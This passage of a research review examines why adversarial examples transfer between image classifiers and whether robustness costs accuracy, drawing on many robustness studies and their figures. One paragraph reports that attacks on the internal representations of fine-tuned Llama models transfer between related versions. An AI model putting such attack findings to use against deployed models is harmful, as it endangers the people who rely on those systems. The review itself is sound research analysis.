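Their method treats the loss as linear near the image. Suppose an attacker may move the image a distance ε, and moving it a fraction α of that distance along the gradient is enough to cause a misclassification. A perturbation of length ε in another direction will also work if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular perturbations add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can work. If the shortest attack needs only a fifth of the allowed distance, up to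 25 can work.

They applied this to MNIST with l2 perturbations of length up to 5. They also tried random perturbations of length 5 made by mixing the directions they had found. The two networks in each row below were of the same kind but had different architectures.

| Networks | Directions that fool the first | Of these, directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
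|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Networks that share 25 directions may share only one weakness. In the derivation, each direction works because it points partly along the same gradient, so a large count can come from one shared weak direction and a generous limit on size. The limit here was an l2 length of 5, which is generous because it allows a typical change of 0.18 per pixel in a 28 by 28 image. Szegedy and colleagues needed about a third of that to reduce accuracy to zero.

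The distances between boundaries are easier to interpret. The boundary of one fully connected network was on average 1.64 away in the direction of an attack on it, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or farther. An attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second one too. The networks have the similar boundaries that BenShmuel's argument depends on, at least on MNIST.

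Shared weaknesses may come more from the data than from a unique minimum. Tramèr and colleagues computed a perturbation without using any network, by subtracting the average image of one digit from that of another, using 3s and 7s. Moving images a distance of 4 along this direction cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic one's from 99.3% to 51% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. These classifiers share a weakness because the classes differ along that direction and each classifier uses the difference. The shared direction that Frei and colleagues derived for KKT points on clustered data also comes from differences between the classes.

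### Any wrong label, or the same wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted one succeeds only if the network gives a label the attacker chose in advance. The two are the same when there are only two classes, as in BenShmuel's argument, but they differ greatly when there are a thousand, as in ImageNet. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Yanpei Liu and colleagues found untargeted examples much more transferable than targeted ones on ImageNet.

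Targeted transfer is the stricter test of whether networks share a boundary. If two networks had the same boundaries and one classified a perturbed image of a cat as a teapot, the other would too. Untargeted transfer can succeed even if their boundaries differ, because a large enough perturbation damages the image, and each network may then make its own mistake.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much this matters. They created adversarial images by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on three other ordinary networks (a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin transformer). They used 500 images that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the average success rate on those three networks for a basic attack, which repeatedly follows the gradient, and for the strongest of six attacks designed to transfer.

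| Attack on ResNet-50 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

Both attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself in every column. A study could report that these networks share most of their weaknesses or almost none, depending on the attack, the size limit and the definition of success. High transfer rates in older papers often come from settings like those in the first column, so they are weak evidence for a shared boundary.

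Low rates are also ambiguous, because the basic attack stops at whatever solution works on the ResNet-50, and another solution might have worked on all four networks. The stronger attack's results show that some such solutions exist. But if the networks had nearly the same boundaries, an attack wouldn't need a special design to work on all of them.

### Ordinary networks share less than robust ones

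Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' weak directions without relying on attack success. For each pixel value in an image, they recorded +1 if raising it would noticeably increase the loss, −1 if raising it would noticeably reduce the loss, and 0 if raising it would make almost no difference. They then calculated the cosine similarity between two networks' recorded values for the same image and averaged it over 100 images.

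The similarity was near zero between ordinary networks of different architectures, and between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It was consistently positive among adversarially trained networks, even those with different architectures. By BenShmuel's argument, ordinary networks should have similar directions of attack because their boundaries are similar.

A near-zero similarity does not rule out every shared weakness. In an image with 150,528 pixel values (224 by 224 in three colours), the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.003, so a similarity of 0.03 is small but still ten times that. An attacker allowed large enough changes to the image could exploit it, which may be one reason strong attacks transfer at a limit of 16/255. The maps also describe the slope of the loss only at the original image, and the slope may change on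 the way to the boundary.

The adversarially trained networks also shared more weaknesses in practice. Basic attacks of size 4/255 transferred between them 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate from the ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary networks. Transfer was more common even though direct attacks of this size fooled the adversarially trained networks only 14% to 42% of the time. On average, a transferred attack was about 18% as successful as a direct attack on the same adversarially trained network.

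Attacks did not always transfer between networks with the same architecture. Basic attacks made against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time, and those made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues had also found poor transfer between networks with the same architecture but different learning tasks.

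Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Defense That Attacks*. They used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means the attacks transferred better.

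| Source of the adversarial examples | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Comparing numbers within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because each column uses the same targets. In both columns, examples from adversarially trained networks transferred better. The difference between the two numbers in the bottom row partly reflects the targets' initial accuracy on unaltered images. Across the 36 architectures that Awad and colleagues trained adversarially, that accuracy was only 50% to 72%.

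Different settings may explain why the 32.88% also looks inconsistent with the near-zero similarity that Wang and colleagues found between ordinary networks. Awad and colleagues used an attack designed to transfer, with the large size limit and untargeted goal that produced the 71.9% in the earlier table. Their sources and targets also included networks from the same family, such as a smaller and a larger DenseNet, and ordinary networks within a family shared many weaknesses.

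To look for an explanation, Awad and colleagues estimated which pixels influenced each prediction. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They suggest that robust networks converge on meaningful parts of objects, so an attack on those parts works on many networks. A single image cannot establish this, but the idea fits both studies. If a dataset contains many fragile patterns and few robust ones, ordinary networks can rely on different fragile patterns, while robust networks are more likely to rely on the same robust ones.

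In these experiments, networks had more weaknesses in common after training that made them less fragile. This reverses the relationship proposed by the one-minimum view, which holds that ordinary training leads every network to the same solution and that their shared fragility follows from this.

### Shared designs, starting weights and data

Ordinary networks that share weaknesses may do so because their builders made the same choices. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, using networks that classify images of faces as real or manipulated by AI. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. This let them compare pairs of detectors that shared a given property with pairs that did not, while holding the other properties fixed.

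They attacked 2,000 manipulated images with changes of up to 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and CW–EOT, which searches for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table gives the percentage-point increase in transfer success when two detectors shared a property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
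| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

BenShmuel's account can explain two of these effects, since different training images may have different best boundaries, and different backbones may be able to express different ones. The effect of pretraining is harder to explain, because pretraining on ImageNet or on face recognition changes the weights that final training starts from but not the final task. If that task had one dominant minimum, the starting point should not matter, yet sharing a starting point raised transfer by 9 to 21 points.

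BenShmuel's argument assumes that training does not start unusually close to some other solution. Pretrained weights may well be that close, and developers often start from them, so the argument may not cover many practical networks.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in language models derived from the same model. They fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and compared 13 versions of it. The internal representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the internal representations transferred well between these versions but hardly ever between independent models.

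Almost all the deepfake detectors were vulnerable, but mostly not to the same adversarial examples. On average, direct attacks with AutoAttack fooled the detectors 99.8% of the time, but only 7.2% of attacks transferred to another detector. The corresponding figures for CW–EOT were nearly 100% and 19.5%.

An average can understate how much the detectors' weaknesses overlap. For each image and target detector, Mamede and colleagues also checked whether any of the attacks made on the other 59 detectors worked. At least one did 96.4% of the time, and 64.5% of the time after they excluded source detectors with the target's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images. These figures are upper limits, because they assume an attacker who has dozens of attempts and knows which one worked. Even so, most weaknesses seem to recur in at least one other detector, though not in all of them.

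### Which versions of the one-minimum view survive

Separately trained networks do not learn exactly the same function on every input. If they did, ordinary attacks would always transfer between networks that differ only in their random seed, but about half of Nakkiran's attacks did not.

Some evidence from MNIST supports the claim that different architectures learn nearly the same boundary. But on natural images, Somepalli and colleagues found different decision regions, and Wang and colleagues found almost unrelated weak directions. BenShmuel's explanation of transfer between architectures depends on this claim. Shared data, pretraining and design explain the transfer without it, and also explain why transfer is so uneven.

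A narrower version is still plausible. Wide networks with the same architecture and training data may learn functions that are similar near real images but differ in detail from run to run. The reproducibility scores support this, and it would explain why attacks transfer between networks trained from different seeds much more often than expected by chance. However, this would be a cluster of similar solutions rather than a single minimum, and a strong implicit bias towards that cluster would produce the same results.

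Gupta and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their seed but allowed large changes, while Wang and colleagues strictly limited the changes but compared different architectures. Neither study tested small attacks on networks that differed only in their seed. A proper test of the narrower version would do this with targeted attacks on many such networks, at several widths. If that version is right, both the transfer rate and the similarity of the weak directions should rise with width, as the agreement between decision regions did.

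## Whether fragility can be removed without losing accuracy

If accuracy and fragility share a cause, changing that cause should affect both. On clustered data, finer labels and a different activation function changed fragility but not accuracy. On real images, making a network robust has usually reduced its accuracy somewhat, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

### Data on which an accurate classifier must be fragile

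In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. In their main example, the strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of inputs and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

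With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 lies 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves this average to 0.03 on the wrong side, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature.

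Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this trade-off on these data. If its error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy against changes of size 2η is at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% accuracy at most 19%.

This happens because the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are right. To be right 99% of the time, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like the same conflicts, but with the weak features pointing to the wrong label. The classifier therefore gets at least four fifths of them wrong, which is 76% of all inputs. In the original 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label.

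In this model, accuracy and fragility both come from using many weak features. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has an accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while one trained against the attack has 95% for both. Accuracy therefore falls as robustness rises, as the non-robust features view predicts. Adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples, because those classifiers all rely on the weak features. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data source.

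The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is milder in real data. Tsipras and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained only on the MNIST features that correlated well with the label were fairly robust without special training. Adding more weakly correlated features raised accuracy but lowered robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet networks. Smaller changes were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks, although the networks also differed in architecture.

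### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image data. They measured the l-infinity distance between images with different labels in four collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet).

| Dataset | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes | Usual attack size |
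|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every row of the table, the classes are more than twice the attack size apart, after a handful of duplicates and very noisy images were left out of the last two collections. It has been proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has perfect accuracy, and no change smaller than r can fool it. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size of 8/255.

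Yang and colleagues point out that the data in the Tsipras model are not separated in this way. The strong feature can have either sign in either class, and normally distributed noise can take any value, so any input could have come from either class.

The reply is correct, but separation is a weak condition. An l-infinity distance of 0.212 requires only one of an image's 3,072 pixel values to differ by that much. Images with random labels would also meet the condition, as long as no two were nearly identical. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible image in each class. With a finite training set, a test image can be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of its own class, even if it is far from both.

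The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues accepted that classifiers that are both accurate and robust might exist for particular benchmarks, but argued that networks could still get their accuracy from non-robust features.

### A robust classifier that is too hard to learn

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that a robust classifier can exist but be infeasible to learn. In their construction, most of an input's coordinates are random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of those signs. One more coordinate is tiny but always has the same sign as the label.

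For a training set of 1,000 examples, the construction uses 16 random signs, which can occur in 65,536 combinations. A classifier that stored the correct label for each combination would be perfectly accurate, and small changes to the input could not affect it. But the training set covers at most 1.5% of the combinations and gives no information about the others. A classifier can also reach perfect accuracy by reading the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate. Prach and Lampert proved that every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% on problems of this kind.

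They then looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10. They sorted directions in image space by how much the images vary along them, kept only some of these, and trained ordinary networks on what was left.

| Directions kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

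The directions with little variance are therefore very useful for classification, but an attacker can overwrite them with small changes. When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 directions with the last 2,560, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for useful but fragile patterns in real images, because Prach and Lampert defined the patterns from the images alone, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had to use trained networks to select theirs.

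The data may allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, but learning one takes many more examples than learning one that is only accurate, so the trade-off may reflect a shortage of training data. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raised robust accuracy by about five percentage points. This result is for l2 changes of up to 36/255, and for networks whose design guarantees that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

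### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss under attack:

min over θ of the average over training examples of [max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights θ that keep that loss low. In practice, each training step first attacks the current images, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels while staying within the size limit. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps, an update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

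In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. It raised robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images adversarially changed by up to 0.031 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, from 0% to 43.5%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 90.3% and robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 82.3%, but the changes were limited to 0.005 per pixel, little more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

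The CIFAR-10 figures have since improved a lot. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026, a very large convolutional network from 2024, has 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76% and 74.97% with a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Robust networks are further behind on the full ImageNet, where even the best of those that Awad and colleagues trained got only 72% of unaltered images right.

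Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from training on synthetic images generated by diffusion models. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only the 50,000 real images, its accuracy was 77.2%, and 56.9% under a gradient attack. When nine tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

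Larger networks and longer training also helped. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which RobustBench also uses. The large network has about three times as many weights as the base network.

| Vision transformer | Training epochs | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
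| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Switching from ordinary to adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, while adding data, weights or computation to adversarial training raises both. Training with a stronger penalty for fragility does not always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues used a method with a setting, β, that controls how strongly training penalises a network when an attack changes its output. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%.

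The best robust network is now slightly more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 networks that Somepalli and colleagues trained. But those ordinary networks were smaller and had no synthetic images, so the comparison doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* similarly points out that comparisons with public leaderboards of ordinary models mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. To measure how much adversarial training still reduces accuracy, researchers would have to train the same transformer in the ordinary way on the same 50 million images.

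Robust accuracy is still about 21 points below ordinary accuracy, and scaling up current methods may not close the gap. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work on scaling found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Even reaching that level would be hard. Prach and Lampert report an estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computation than training a recent large language model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still describes robustness on this dataset as unsolved.

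These results count against the strongest geometric view, which holds that high-dimensional classifiers must be fragile at these perturbation sizes. They are weaker evidence about BenShmuel's single minimum, because adversarial training changes the loss, and BenShmuel could reply that the new loss has a different best solution. The non-robust features view fits the results best, since it predicts that accuracy drops when a network has to stop using fragile patterns, and drops less when the network has enough data to learn robust ones.

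### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. During adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images typically rises and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images.

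Lack of capacity does not explain why networks struggle to be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert trained networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even under l2 changes of size 1, but did much worse on new images. They also built a single architecture that could reach either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function. None of their networks both generalised well and fitted the training data robustly.

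Standard remedies for overfitting can improve accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to several robust training methods. With one method, dropout raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and for some methods robust accuracy fell slightly.

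### Implicit bias in robust training

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, asked whether the optimiser contributes to fragility. If each input number can change by up to ε, the best attack on a linear classifier lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (the l1 norm).

The l1 norm of the weights can differ greatly between classifiers whose weight vectors have the same Euclidean length. A classifier with a single weight of 1 and one with 100 weights of 0.1 both have length 1, but their l1 norms are 1 and 10. Changing every input number by 0.05 can lower the first classifier's score by 0.05 and the second's by 0.5.

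Tsilivis and colleagues studied data that some linear classifier can fit robustly. They proved that, even in robust training, gradient flow converges to the direction of the weights with the smallest ordinary length (l2 norm) among those that classify every training point robustly. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, tends towards weights with a small l1 norm. In one simulation without attacks, the two algorithms generalised about equally well. In robust training with few examples, the gap between training and test results differed between the two algorithms by more than 20 percentage points.

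The architecture can have the same effect as the optimiser. Writing every weight as the difference of two squares doesn't change which functions the classifier can compute, but it makes gradient descent tend towards solutions with a small l1 norm. In the simulations, the classifier then generalised more robustly.

They also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. With ordinary training, the choice of method hardly affected test accuracy. With attacks of size 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust accuracy was about four points higher on test images, and it avoided robust overfitting.

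Changing the optimiser changed robust accuracy but barely affected ordinary accuracy. This supports the idea that the optimiser's implicit bias affects fragility, but not that the same bias must produce both accuracy and fragility. No single bias was best. In convolutional networks, gradient descent generalised more robustly than sign descent.

### Longer ordinary training

An ordinary network might also be fragile because its training stopped too soon. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, distinguish directions in which the data vary a lot, which they call on-manifold, from directions in which the data vary little. If the on-manifold directions do not fully separate the classes, a classifier also has to use the low-variance directions, which gradient descent learns slowly.

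Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Having a beak separates every case. Suppose birds' wing lengths run from −1 to 19 on some scale, and insects' from −19 to 1. The beak feature is +1 for birds and −1 for insects. The hardest bird to classify has a wing length of −1.

| Weight on wing length | Weight on beak | Score of the hardest bird | Its distance from the boundary |
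|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

Both classifiers label every bird and insect correctly, so accuracy doesn't show that the first one is fragile. Further training would increase the relative weight on the beak and move the boundary away from the data.

Training is slow because the loss curves sharply in directions where the data vary a lot, so gradient descent needs a small step size to remain stable and makes little progress in the other directions. Haldar and colleagues found that, in logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with the square of the ratio between the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. A ratio of 10 therefore means about 100 times as many steps. The loss can fall quickly at first and look as if it has converged, because only the inputs in the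 overlap still need the low-variance directions.

Second-order optimisers avoid the problem by taking larger steps where the curvature is low. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), the preprint of the same study, compared the optimiser Adam with a version that uses KFAC, an estimate of the curvature. The networks were convolutional and were not trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs and test accuracy hardly changed afterwards. Robust accuracy kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs, and rose faster with KFAC. At a perturbation size of 0.3, it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Adam for 4,000 epochs reached a robust accuracy of about 60% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

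These figures would be remarkable if correct, because other ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at that size. But the preprint used only one kind of attack, which follows the gradient of the loss. After thousands of epochs, a network's scores can become so large that the loss is almost flat around each image, and such an attack may then miss nearby images that the network misclassifies. Walter and colleagues produced the same flatness just by multiplying a network's scores, which does not move its decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 figure in particular needs caution until someone tests these networks with attacks that do not depend on the size of the scores.

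The improvement also disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, which many modern image networks have. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards equal margins for all training points instead of the largest possible margin.

In these experiments, measured robustness rose while accuracy stayed the same, so slow convergence seems to cause fragility but not accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that gradient descent prefers fragile solutions in the limit, because robustness should then stop improving as training continues. Haldar and colleagues reply that the proof by Frei and colleagues uses attacks about as large as the differences between the classes, whereas their own work concerns much smaller attacks.

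Their account also seems to conflict with the results of Prach and Lampert, in which low-variance directions are the ones a robust classifier cannot use. Both can be right if some low-variance directions separate the classes by more than an attacker can move an image, as the beak does. The last 1,024 directions of CIFAR-10 contain only 0.02% of the variance, which is far too little to separate the classes that widely. It is less clear how many directions in real images are like the beak.

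### Training networks to overfit

Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021), in *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, deliberately made generalisation worse in some of their training runs. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has larger images. In the normal runs, accuracy on held-out images rose throughout. In the others, a higher learning rate made the networks overfit, and held-out accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs and then fell. Under one of three attacks, the success rate rose with accuracy in the normal runs but settled at 50–60% in the overfitted ones. They concluded that overfitting makes networks more robust, and that adversarial examples are part of the familiar trade-off between fitting the training data and generalising.

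The design of the experiment could have produced this result by itself. Pedraza and colleagues made the adversarial examples for the network at the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, then tested the same examples on the network at other epochs. In the normal runs, the best epoch was usually the last, so we would expect the attack's success rate to rise towards the end. In the overfitted runs, the best epoch came early, so we would expect the success rate to fall afterwards. The curves therefore measure how well examples transfer between stages of training. Measuring the network's fragility at each stage would have required new examples made for that stage.

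A separate estimate of the size of change needed to fool the network gives the conclusion some support. The estimate rose from at most about 1 to between 1 and 5 on STL-10, but its average stayed about the same on CIFAR-10. Other experiments are evidence against the conclusion. Nakkiran's network became fragile when it fitted wrong labels, and the networks that Liu and colleagues steered to bad minima were easier to fool than those that generalised.

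The disagreement may arise partly because there is more than one kind of robustness. In the supplement to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) separate adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold from ordinary ones, which leave it. They report that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation, because the data source could have produced them, while robustness to ordinary adversarial examples is independent of generalisation. Overfitting should then make a network more vulnerable to changes along the manifold, but could increase or decrease its vulnerability to changes that leave the manifold, depending on the data and the training method.
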